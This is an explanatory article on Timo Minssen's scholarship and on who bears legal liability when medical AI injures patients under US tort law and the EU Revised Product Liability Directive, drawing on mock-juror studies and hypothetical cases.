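# Timo Minssen on liability for harms caused by medical AI

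## Minssen's work on medical AI and the law of liability

Medical AI is software, usually built with machine learning, that informs or makes decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Some programs help a radiologist read a mammogram or a surgeon spot polyps in the bowel. Others diagnose patients from an image with no specialist involved. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed more than 690 AI-based devices onto the market by late 2023. Some of this software's mistakes injure patients, and the law of liability determines who, if anyone, must compensate them.

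Suppose a program checks the brain scan of a patient with a severe headache and reports no bleeding. The radiologist agrees, the hospital sends the patient home, and the patient turns out to have a haemorrhage. The radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer may each have a factually correct reason to blame someone or something else. The radiologist can point out that the hospital chose the program and told its staff to use it. The hospital can answer that reading the scan was the radiologist's job. The manufacturer can point to instructions that require a human to read every scan, or to the hospital's ageing scanner, whose images differ from those in the training data.

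Uncertainty about liability can discourage the use of medical AI even before anyone sues. Delegates at the HLTH Europe conference in Amsterdam in June 2026 heard that clinicians were hesitating over new tools because it was unclear whether the hospital, the clinician or the developer would be at fault, as Alexander (2026) reported in *HLTH Europe panel on AI liability in healthcare*. *Understanding Liability Risk*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that outsized worries about liability can also make healthcare organisations conservative about adopting AI.

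Timo Minssen, who has written about liability for medical AI with several co-authors, is professor of law at the University of Copenhagen and founding director of its Center for Advanced Studies in Bioscience Innovation Law (CeBIL). Minssen also leads Inter-CeBIL, a research programme linking Copenhagen with Harvard, Cambridge and the Technical University of Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds the programme with a five-year grant of up to 50 million Danish kroner, according to Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences. The University of Copenhagen's profile, *Timo Minssen*, lists intellectual property, competition and regulatory law as Minssen's core research areas, and injury law is not central to Minssen's career. The doctoral thesis was on the patenting of biopharmaceutical technology in the United States and Europe.

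### What an injured patient must prove

A patient who sues normally carries the burden of proof, and what the patient must prove depends on the kind of liability. Under fault-based liability, defendants must pay compensation only if they behaved carelessly or wrongly. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* explains that under the national laws of EU countries, a victim who brings a fault-based claim must prove damage, fault and causality. American law requires much the same, in slightly different terms. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (seldom in doubt between a doctor and a patient), breached it, and thereby caused damage. A doctor breaches this duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a competent practitioner in the same specialty.

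Strict liability is a duty to compensate that arises without proof of carelessness. It applies here mainly through product liability, which makes a manufacturer, or another firm in the supply chain, liable for harm caused by a defective product. The patient does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

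Duffourc and Gerke found the two legal systems "remarkably similar" in this respect. Both generally tie a manufacturer's liability to a defect in the product and a healthcare provider's liability to fault. The patient with the missed haemorrhage would therefore need evidence that a competent colleague would have seen the bleed to hold the radiologist liable, and evidence that the program was defective to hold the manufacturer liable. One wrong answer is weak evidence of a defect, since no diagnostic test is right every time.

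Causation is a separate question in both cases. If the radiologist would have missed the bleed without any software, the program's error made no difference to the outcome. No one's error affected the outcome if the haemorrhage was already untreatable when the patient arrived.

### Why breach and causation are hard to show

Older software made the patient's task easier because the simplest programs follow explicit "if-then" rules that a person wrote. If a rule contains the wrong dose of a drug, an expert witness can find the rule, show that it produced the advice, and ask the manufacturer who wrote it and who checked it. Duffourc and Gerke call this transparent software white-box AI and say that existing law can trace the injuries it causes to a manufacturer or a healthcare provider.

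Deep learning removes that trail. Developers train an artificial neural network on a large body of data, and the patterns it learns there determine its behaviour. The engineers can describe how they built the network, but they cannot say exactly why it gave a particular answer for a particular patient. Such a system is called black-box AI because its users, and often its makers, cannot reconstruct how it got from input to output. Hospitals want these systems because the same complexity often makes them more accurate.

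Duffourc and Gerke cite an example that shows how opacity bears on fault. A system that sorted pneumonia patients by risk rated those with asthma as low risk. It had learned from medical records in which asthma patients had better outcomes because hospitals gave them a higher level of care. A doctor who could see why the system gave that rating would reject it at once, but one who saw only the words "low risk" would have much less reason to doubt it, and a patient who later sued would find it harder to argue that trusting the result was careless.

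The claim against the manufacturer faces a different obstacle. The patient has to identify a failing, such as unrepresentative training data or inadequate testing, and then show that it led to the specific output that caused the harm. Finding the failing may be feasible, but linking it to the output is difficult because nobody can inspect the part of the process that connects them.

Developers have tried to solve this with explainable AI, which uses a second, simpler algorithm to approximate the black box and generate a reason for its output after the fact. Duffourc and Gerke caution that this reason may not be the true one. Such an explanation would therefore enter a trial as a plausible reconstruction, and the other side's expert could offer a different one.

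Software that changes makes the problem harder. A "locked" system always gives the same output for the same input, but an "adaptive" system keeps learning from new data while hospitals use it. If the hospital still has the version it used, an expert can reproduce a locked system's mistake a year later by running the patient's scan through it again. An adaptive system may no longer make the mistake by then, and the data that changed its behaviour may have come from the hospital rather than the manufacturer.

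*Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, an article on legal uncertainty and patient safety, describes developers, hospitals and clinicians as a diffuse network in which failures are difficult to trace. The article also raises the problem of foreseeability. Negligence law generally holds people responsible for harm they could have anticipated, but the behaviour of many AI systems is hard to anticipate. According to *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a court may have to decide whether a wrong output came from the tool, the way the provider used it, or both, and then whether the injury resulted from that output or from other conduct.

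The answers to these questions depend heavily on how much a human checks the software. Viz ICH, an American product that detects bleeding in the brain, analyses CT scans alongside the radiologist's usual reading and quickly alerts a specialist if it finds something. If both miss a bleed, the harm has two possible causes. ChestLink, which has the CE mark that allows sale in the EU, produces reports on chest X-rays with no radiologist in the first-line analysis. The causal chain is shorter there, but the patient also loses the most familiar defendant, a doctor who misread the image. Duffourc and Gerke observe that a program technically able to work alone counts as non-autonomous if the manufacturer's instructions require an expert's involvement.

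Many cases will be more ordinary than this. If a hospital uses a program on children when its instructions restrict it to adults, a lawyer can prove the mistake without knowing anything about neural networks. Cases are harder when everybody followed the instructions.

Better evidence may not help in those cases, and this is the more serious part of Duffourc and Gerke's argument. They describe injuries for which patients could have no successful claim against anyone. The software worked as designed, the manufacturer complied with the safety regulations, and the doctors and the hospital were reasonable in choosing and using it and could not have known that its output was wrong. A complete record would only confirm that nobody had been at fault. Rules that make proof easier would help a patient who has a good claim and cannot document it, but would do little for one whose injury involved no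 breach and no legally recognised defect. That patient would need a different basis for liability or some other source of compensation.

Duffourc and Gerke reach this conclusion by applying the law to three hypothetical scenarios. This is good evidence of a gap in the rules, but not of how often it affects real patients. They had made a shorter version of the argument about Europe a year earlier in *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* (2023), warning that some patients might be unable to sue successfully under either strict or fault-based rules. One of the two proposals they criticised has since become law as the Revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026. The European Commission decided in February 2025 to withdraw the other, the AI Liability Directive (Clifford Chance, *AI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

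### Which texts are Minssen's

In *Legal and Ethical Issues in Medical AI*, slides for a talk in Edinburgh on 31 May 2019, Minssen (2019) listed "liability across complex value chain" among the regulatory challenges, meaning liability for damage from faults in software, connectivity or machines that different firms may have supplied. It appeared beside questions about cybersecurity and about when an app counts as a medical device. Most of the talk concerned data, privacy and intellectual property. Minssen concluded that both substantive and procedural law needed "recalibration" for AI and big data in general, but the slides contain no specific proposal on who should pay for an injury.

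*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Healthcare* (2020), a long book chapter by Sara Gerke, Minssen and Harvard Law School professor Glenn Cohen, aims to map the field and suggest directions for resolving its problems. It briefly explains what AI is and describes American and European strategies, then discusses four ethical challenges: informed consent, safety and transparency, fairness and bias, and data privacy. It then covers five legal challenges in the United States and Europe: safety and effectiveness, liability, data protection, cybersecurity, and intellectual property.

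Minssen's most focused publication on liability is *AI Insurance*, which he wrote with Stern, Goldfarb and Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan. It appeared in April 2022 in *NEJM Catalyst*, a journal about healthcare delivery. The four argue that well-designed liability insurance could reduce the uncertainty that holds back good medical AI. The article starts from hospitals' slow adoption of AI, a natural starting point for a scholar of innovation law, so its emphasis differs from that of work that begins with the injured patient.

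Also in 2022, *AI and Data as Medical Devices*, by Cohen, Minssen and colleagues, introduced part of a book on the regulation of medical devices, a field related to liability but distinct from it. Regulators mainly decide what a company may sell and on what conditions, while liability law deals with injuries after they happen.

Minssen's collaborators, writing without him, produced much of the detailed analysis of injury claims. Cohen, Slottje and Gerke (2024), in *Medical AI and tort liability*, cover malpractice by physicians, failures of informed consent, the corporate liability of hospitals and the liability of developers, chiefly under American law. They also cover preemption, the rule by which federal regulation can displace claims under state law. Price, Gerke and Cohen published another chapter on American liability law in the same year. Duffourc and Gerke wrote both of their articles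 without other co-authors, including the one that makes the argument about injuries that no one must compensate.

Minssen shares projects and co-authors with other scholars who write on liability, so their conclusions are easily mistaken for his. He is a co-principal investigator of CLASSICA, an EU-funded project on AI-assisted surgery. Duffourc and Gerke have both worked on it, and it funded the chapter by Cohen, Slottje and Gerke. Minssen may well agree with most of their conclusions, but the position on liability that he has most clearly put his name to is the one on insurance.

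Minssen has published little on the subject since, and no article or talk by him from 2025 or 2026 devoted to liability for medical AI has come to light, though one may exist. A Cambridge workshop in November 2024, part of the Inter-CeBIL research programme he leads, covered the responsibilities of developers, healthcare professionals and the organisations that deploy AI, under both negligence and product liability law. In February 2025, *AI in Medicine*, by Minssen and Corrales Compagnucci, introduced the programme on a Harvard health-law blog and opened a series of posts by its researchers. When the series ended that November, CeBIL published an announcement, *Innovation, Law, and Ethics in International Bioscience* (2025), in which the topic closest to liability was governance and accountability for generative AI in health.

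## When a doctor or hospital is liable

The abstract of a 2020 chapter by Gerke and colleagues, including Minssen, stresses the need for a healthcare system that promotes trust but proposes no test for when a clinician is liable. The most detailed test is by Gerke, Cohen and Nicholson Price, who published a first version in 2019 and expanded it in their 2024 chapter on American law. Minssen did not co-write either work.

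### The migraine example

Price, Gerke and Cohen imagine a doctor treating a new patient for chronic migraines. The standard treatment, "Oldrug," is a triptan with known, moderate side effects. The alternative, "Newdrug," is approved only for a different use in cancer patients. Observational studies suggest that it may reduce migraines dramatically, but its side effects can be severe, so current practice discourages it for migraine. An AI system built into the electronic health record recommends one of the two drugs. The doctor prescribes one, and the patient either recovers or is harmed.

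| AI recommends | Doctor prescribes | Patient | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldrug | Oldrug | Recovers | No |
| Oldrug | Oldrug | Injured | No |
| Oldrug | Newdrug | Recovers | No |
| Oldrug | Newdrug | Injured | Yes |
| Newdrug | Newdrug | Recovers | No |
| Newdrug | Newdrug | Injured | Yes, but this could change |
| Newdrug | Oldrug | Recovers | No |
| Newdrug | Oldrug | Injured | No, but this could change |

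The AI's recommendation does not affect whether the doctor is liable, because courts compare the doctor with other competent doctors, who would have prescribed Oldrug. A patient who recovers has no injury to sue over. If Oldrug harms the patient, the doctor has still met the standard of care. The doctor faces liability only if Newdrug causes the injury, because the patient can then show both harm and a departure from that standard.

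If the AI correctly recommended Newdrug but the doctor chose Oldrug, the injured patient probably has no claim, even though the medical record may contain the advice that would have prevented the injury.

Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that malpractice law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already plan to do. A doctor who plans to prescribe Oldrug can safely consult the system and ignore it if it disagrees. The software may still save time by bringing up the standard treatment and the guidelines that support it. But patients do not benefit when its advice is better than current practice, and hospitals have less reason to buy a system whose best recommendations their doctors will not follow. Gerke made the same point in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025).

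The table is a prediction from general principles. When the three wrote, no court had directly decided how AI changes the standard of care. Lawsuits involving AI remain scarce. Richard Anderson, who heads The Doctors Company, the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost none, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). The nearest precedents concern software in general. Stanford HAI analysed 51 such cases and found that doctors' use of software in care decisions was a common source of claims.

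### If following AI became standard care

Two of the eight answers could change. In the first case, the AI wrongly recommends Newdrug, the doctor prescribes it and it injures the patient. The doctor is probably liable today, but would have a good defence if competent doctors commonly followed such recommendations. In the second case, the AI correctly recommends Newdrug, but the doctor prescribes Oldrug, with a bad result. The standard of care protects the doctor today, but ignoring the AI could one day count as a breach.

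Price, Gerke and Cohen expect the law to protect doctors who follow AI recommendations long before it penalises those who ignore them. They base this on the "respectable minority" or "two schools of thought" doctrine, which typically protects doctors who practise as a respectable minority of the profession does, even if that practice is outdated. Once enough doctors follow AI recommendations, the doctrine will protect them too, while still protecting colleagues who keep to the older treatment. Until then, a doctor who departs from the standard of care on AI advice runs a greater legal risk than one who does not.

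The standard of care is likely to change field by field. Clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommendations from professional societies and practice guidelines would help a doctor argue that following a particular system is accepted practice. A court would still hear expert witnesses and decide based on what competent doctors do. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that AI was not yet part of the standard of care but might soon be.

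Even then, the standard would hardly require doctors to follow the AI blindly. Price, Gerke and Cohen give the example of a system that recommends a very high dose of thalidomide to a pregnant patient with mild nausea. The harder cases involve black-box AI that gives wrong but plausible advice. A court might then ask whether the doctor should have checked how the developer built and validated the system, a question the three leave open.

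### What potential jurors think

In American malpractice trials, a jury often decides whether the doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might respond, using the scenario from the 2019 article by Price, Gerke and Cohen. A woman has ovarian cancer, and her hospital routinely uses a system called Oncology-AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions, and in all of them the treatment harmed the patient.

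Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher score means a lower risk of liability. The survey ran in March 2020 with a nationally representative American sample. The analysis covered 1,356 of the 2,060 people who completed it, and the main reason for excluding the others was failed comprehension checks. Including everyone did not change the results.

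In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults surveyed in 2023. The mean ratings from both American samples were as follows:

| Dose the doctor gave | Had the AI recommended it? | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
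| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, participants rated a doctor who overrode the AI to give the standard dose slightly lower than one who gave the nonstandard dose on its advice. In 2023, the two ratings were statistically equivalent. If jurors thought as the migraine table predicts, the first doctor would have scored well above the second. Participants cared about standard care, but they also gave doctors credit for following the software. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability law is unlikely to undermine the use of such systems and may even encourage it.

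The size of that credit is less certain. The AI's support was worth about 1.2 points to a doctor in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, and about 0.4 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues call the 2023 result a replication, and the pattern did hold, but the effect was about a third as large. The later survey worded its question somewhat differently, so the drop may not mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

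In both experiments, participants judged one invented case. They heard no opposing experts, did not deliberate and were not asked for a verdict. Price, Gerke and Cohen, discussing the 2020 results, add that most malpractice cases never reach a jury and that what doctors do will matter more than what laypeople think. But they accept that lay opinion may be a hint that the standard of care will change sooner than expected. Jurors' attitudes can also matter in cases that never go to trial, because settlements depend partly on what each side thinks a jury would do.

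The evidence from radiology is less favourable to doctors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. *NEJM AI* published the main study in May 2025 (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). The study recruited 1,334 American adults (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Participants considered a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer from which the patient died.

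When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had not, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. But a radiologist may gain little protection when the AI missed the abnormality too, according to notes to an episode of the podcast Code & Cure.

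A radiologist in this position does not have the migraine doctor's defence, because overlooking a visible bleed is not accepted practice, while prescribing Oldrug is standard care even when it fails. The patient must show that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and the AI's flag seems to be evidence that it was visible. That evidence is weaker if the program also flags many healthy scans, and fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when the researchers told them the system's error rate. A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to know that rate.

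Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* also reported a follow-up using the brain-bleed case, in which 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when he or she had reviewed the flagged scan once, but 53% did when there had been two reviews. Reading scans twice takes time that the software was supposed to save. Bernstein's other worry is defensive medicine, in which doctors order further scans and examinations mainly to protect themselves.

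These cases were also invented, and whenever the radiologist and the AI disagreed, the AI was right. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm injures no one, so that decision never reaches a jury. The experiments show how jurors might judge disagreements that lead to injury, which may be a small share of all disagreements.

### Whether deference would erode doctors' skills

Michael Froomkin, Joelle Pineau and Ian Kerr see a danger in making AI part of the standard of care. If doctors risk being sued for rejecting the software's recommendations, they will defer to it and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to judge it. The software may also get worse as patients and treatments change and its training data go out of date. Health care could then end up worse than it would have been without AI, with no doctors left who could repair it.

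Price, Gerke and Cohen think this relatively unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because the respectable-minority doctrine lets doctors go on practising as they do now. That answers the legal part of the objection, and the 2023 ratings give it some support, since participants were about as forgiving of a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice as of one who accepted it. But the doctrine preserves skills only if enough doctors keep practising the old way. A doctor who has read about the radiology experiments may defer to the AI anyway, and a hospital can require its staff to use a system.

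### How liability reaches the hospital

A hospital can be liable for its own conduct or for that of its staff. Under vicarious liability, it is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the hospital itself was not at fault. The patient must prove that someone, such as a nurse or doctor who used AI carelessly, committed malpractice and was an employee acting within the job.

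Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so this route is often unavailable. The patient may still be able to rely on apparent authority. Under the test Price, Gerke and Cohen take from a Minnesota Supreme Court decision, the hospital must have presented the doctor as acting on its behalf, or knowingly allowed it, and the patient must have relied on that. Courts have disagreed over whether patients must also prove that they would have refused treatment had they known the doctor was a contractor, but the trend is against requiring this.

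Both routes work the same way with AI as without it, as long as a person was at fault. They are harder to apply to software that works without a doctor. The legal scholar Scott Schweikart has suggested that a hospital could not be vicariously liable for a fully autonomous system, because the system would be outside its control. Price, Gerke and Cohen reply that apparent authority does not depend on control and so might still apply. They consider it speculative for now whether a court would ever treat software as the wrongdoer whose fault passes to the hospital.

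The hospital's own negligence may be a better basis for such a claim. American hospitals must check doctors' competence before admitting them to the medical staff, and typically again every two years. A patient could argue that a hospital "hires" an AI system in much the same way, so it should review the system's past errors, certification and fit with existing staff, and later repeat the review. Courts may find the comparison with an employee far-fetched. Even if they accept it, they would judge the hospital against what other hospitals do, and in 2024 hospitals had little settled practice for reviewing AI systems.

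Price, Gerke and Cohen think a claim of negligent supervision is less likely to succeed, because it would require the hospital to oversee treatment decisions as doctors make them, and courts have seldom imposed that duty even for human staff. They doubt that a court would require a hospital to monitor every AI recommendation, especially when the system is opaque.

A third possibility is a duty to evaluate products before using them. In *Parker v St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a device that the treating doctor had chosen. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants, but worried that such a duty might raise costs while adding little to safety, since a hospital has far less data than the FDA. Price, Gerke and Cohen think the problem is worse for AI, because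 hospitals lack the expertise to test opaque systems and the FDA never reviews many of them. They tentatively favor leaving these cases to claims of negligent selection or claims against the manufacturer.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible if they require the use of a particular product and it causes harm. Legislators who protected doctors in this way would need a rule like the second one too. A claim against a hospital often begins with proof of the doctor's fault, and without such a rule, a patient who could no longer sue the doctor might find it harder to recover compensation from anyone.

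### AI note-taking

An AI scribe listens to a consultation, drafts a summary and sends it to the clinician for review. The American healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente announced in August 2024 that it was giving its clinicians a scribe, and by July 2026 scribes were nearly standard in primary care, according to *Who's really liable when your AI scribe makes a mistake* (Payerchin, 2026).

*Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke and colleagues, 2025) examines who is responsible when such a summary is wrong and a patient is harmed. It focuses on cancer care, where more than 400 types of disease each have their own terminology and errors are more likely. The United States does not regulate current transcription tools as medical devices, so parties other than the FDA have to make sure they are safe.

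Suppose a patient tells her oncologist that she still takes a blood thinner, but the AI scribe's note records that she has stopped. The oncologist approves the note without reading it closely. A surgeon relies on it, and the patient bleeds badly during an operation. On ordinary principles, the claim against the oncologist is fairly strong, because a careful oncologist would have corrected the note. The surgeon's liability depends on whether a competent surgeon would have asked the patient again. The hospital may be vicariously liable for either of them, and may itself have been negligent if it introduced the scribe without testing it on oncology consultations.

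The migraine doctor could fall back on standard care, but a clinician who signs a false note has no similar fallback. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, an article from August 2026, says that under existing precedent the clinician is responsible for what goes into the record. It also says that review is a weak safeguard because people tend to trust automated output and clinicians have little time or training for fact-checking. There are no established standards for audit trails showing how a note was produced. If nobody kept the recording, the patient and the oncologist might have to argue from memory about what she said.

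### Fault law in Europe

Each European country sets its own fault law, and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive left this unchanged. CEPA's *Europe struggles to address AI liability* criticises this arrangement as fragmented and calls for common European rules. A hospital group operating in several countries therefore has to consider each country's law on fault and proof.

In Germany, the patient must prove much the same things as in the United States, but the procedure is different. No jury decides the case, and the court routinely appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether the doctor met the standard of care.

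Tacconelli and colleagues therefore gave the ovarian cancer scenario to 248 German doctors as well. The doctors were more lenient than the American public, rating the decisions about two-thirds of a point higher on average. They gave an average of about 6 out of 7 to a colleague who accepted the AI's advice, whether or not the dose was standard. A colleague who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice averaged 5.79, not significantly lower. When 1,358 German laypeople rated the decisions, they gave lower ratings overall and paid more attention to whether the treatment was standard.

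The doctors came from four academic hospitals and may lack the forensic experience of court-appointed experts, and fewer took part than the researchers had wanted. Still, the result gives German doctors little reason to use AI only for confirmation. If court experts think as these doctors did, a German oncologist who follows nonstandard advice from an established system may face less legal risk than the migraine example suggests for an American doctor.

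## When the manufacturer is liable

If doctors aren't liable for following an AI system's advice, a patient injured by bad advice may have to sue the company that made the system. Europe has just made such claims easier, while American law still has obstacles to them that predate medical AI.

### Obstacles in American law

Price, Gerke and Cohen imagine an AI system for cancer treatment whose developer trained it mainly on data from White patients. It recommends the wrong dose for a Black patient, the doctor follows the advice and the patient gets worse. To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. Under strict product liability, which American law introduced in the 1960s, the patient could instead argue that the narrow training data made the design defective, or that the developer should have warned doctors about the data.

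Most American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software. They have reasoned that the program only advises the doctor, who makes the decision, so the developer supplies a service rather than a product. That reasoning is weaker for black-box AI, because the doctor may be unable to check the advice, and Price, Gerke and Cohen think the courts could change their approach. A patient might also point out that the FDA regulates some of this software as a medical device but does not regulate medical services.

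But if the software is a device, preemption may protect the developer. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones or add to them, and whether this blocks a lawsuit depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked claims over a catheter that ruptured in a patient's coronary artery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, which requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through its 510(k) process, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

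Almost all AI devices on the American market came through 510(k). Only three had premarket approval when Price, Gerke and Cohen wrote, so preemption protected very few developers. The Supreme Court has not decided whether preemption also protects devices that took a third route, De Novo classification, which is for new products of low or moderate risk. For most patients, preemption is a smaller obstacle than persuading a court that the software is a product.

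### Europe's new directive

Gerke, Minssen and Cohen warned in 2020 that Europe was not yet ready for the liability problems medical AI would bring. The EU's common rules on defective products, which dated from 1985, required the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, and had no provisions on disclosure of evidence. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the recitals (explanatory passages) of their *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) that new technologies, including AI, had made it unclear what counted as a product, and that growing technical complexity made liability harder to prove.

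Minssen's two main publications on liability appeared before the European Commission proposed the Revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, in September 2022. No comment by him on that directive or on the AI Liability Directive has been found.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The directive originally applied only to products from after 9 December. Since the 1985 rules cover only products from before 9 December, neither set of rules would have covered a product launched that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

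Systems already on the market stay under the 1985 rules until they change substantially. The Parliament and Council say that a product substantially modified by an update or by an AI system's continuous learning should count as newly placed on the market when the change happens. A hospital's system could therefore start under the old rules and later come under the new ones.

Many member states have been slow to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4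 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Patients generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone, so in a country that misses the deadline they would have to rely on the older national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under the directive, software is a product, whether the customer installs it on a hospital computer or uses it through the cloud, and an AI developer is a manufacturer. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

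When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, so a patient in Spain would not have to sue a Californian developer in California.

A hospital may also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the recitals treat publicly funded services as commercial for this purpose. A hospital that trains its own sepsis alarm and uses it on patients could therefore face strict liability for a defect. The same applies to a hospital that buys a system and substantially modifies it without the original manufacturer's consent, for instance by retraining it for a purpose the manufacturer had not foreseen. Strict liability is a heavier burden than the fault-based claims hospitals usually face, and it may discourage them from adapting software to their own patients.

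### What makes medical AI defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public may expect, not what the particular patient or doctor expected. It must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, safety regulations and the needs of the intended users. Expectations are especially high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective.

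Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe. In the example of the missed haemorrhage, the instruction that a human must read every scan would be relevant, but a court could still find the program defective. If it did, the radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the patient, because the directive does not allow a reduction when a third party contributed to the harm.

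The directive also requires courts to consider how the ability to learn after sale affects a product. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create obligations.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates. If an adaptive system starts making errors two years after a hospital buys it, the developer cannot defend itself simply by saying that the system was safe on delivery. The directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, though, and they are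 not liable for harm caused by an owner's failure to install a security update they supplied.

### Evidence and presumptions

Patients still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. But once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may have to compile documents for the case, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. Manufacturers can also ask for the patient's evidence.

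The directive then helps patients with five rebuttable presumptions, meaning facts that the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves them:

| What has to be shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect |
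| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A malfunction is much less obvious when a program recommends the wrong drug for plausible reasons. The second presumption covers a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation, which could matter when nobody can reconstruct what an AI system did.

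The last presumption best fits black-box AI. The recitals' signs of excessive difficulty include innovative medical devices, machine learning and any causal link that would require the patient to explain how an AI system works internally. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove it. National laws may differ, because Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make this presumption easier to use. Reed Smith notes that the directive does not expressly allow such a difference, so the courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

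### The development-risk defence and time limits

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company knew, and it includes the period when the company controlled the product.

A developer can test whether a black-box system gives unsafe advice to certain patients without understanding why it does so. If a larger trial with existing methods would have revealed the defect, the defence that nobody could have discovered it should fail. That defence is more plausible when the error depends on something researchers did not yet know, such as an interaction between two drugs.

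Member states can keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence, or introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them. Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, so the same AI error could lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

Patients have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. This could matter for software that stays in use for many years, such as a program that missed an early cancer.

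### A black-box error that is nobody's fault

Duffourc and Gerke tested the 2022 proposals for both directives on two hypothetical black-box systems. One predicts where a cancer began when doctors have found only its spread, and a doctor bases treatment on a wrong prediction. The other reads chest X-rays without a radiologist and reports an abnormal one as normal. In both cases, the software works as designed and everyone involved has followed the rules and taken reasonable care.

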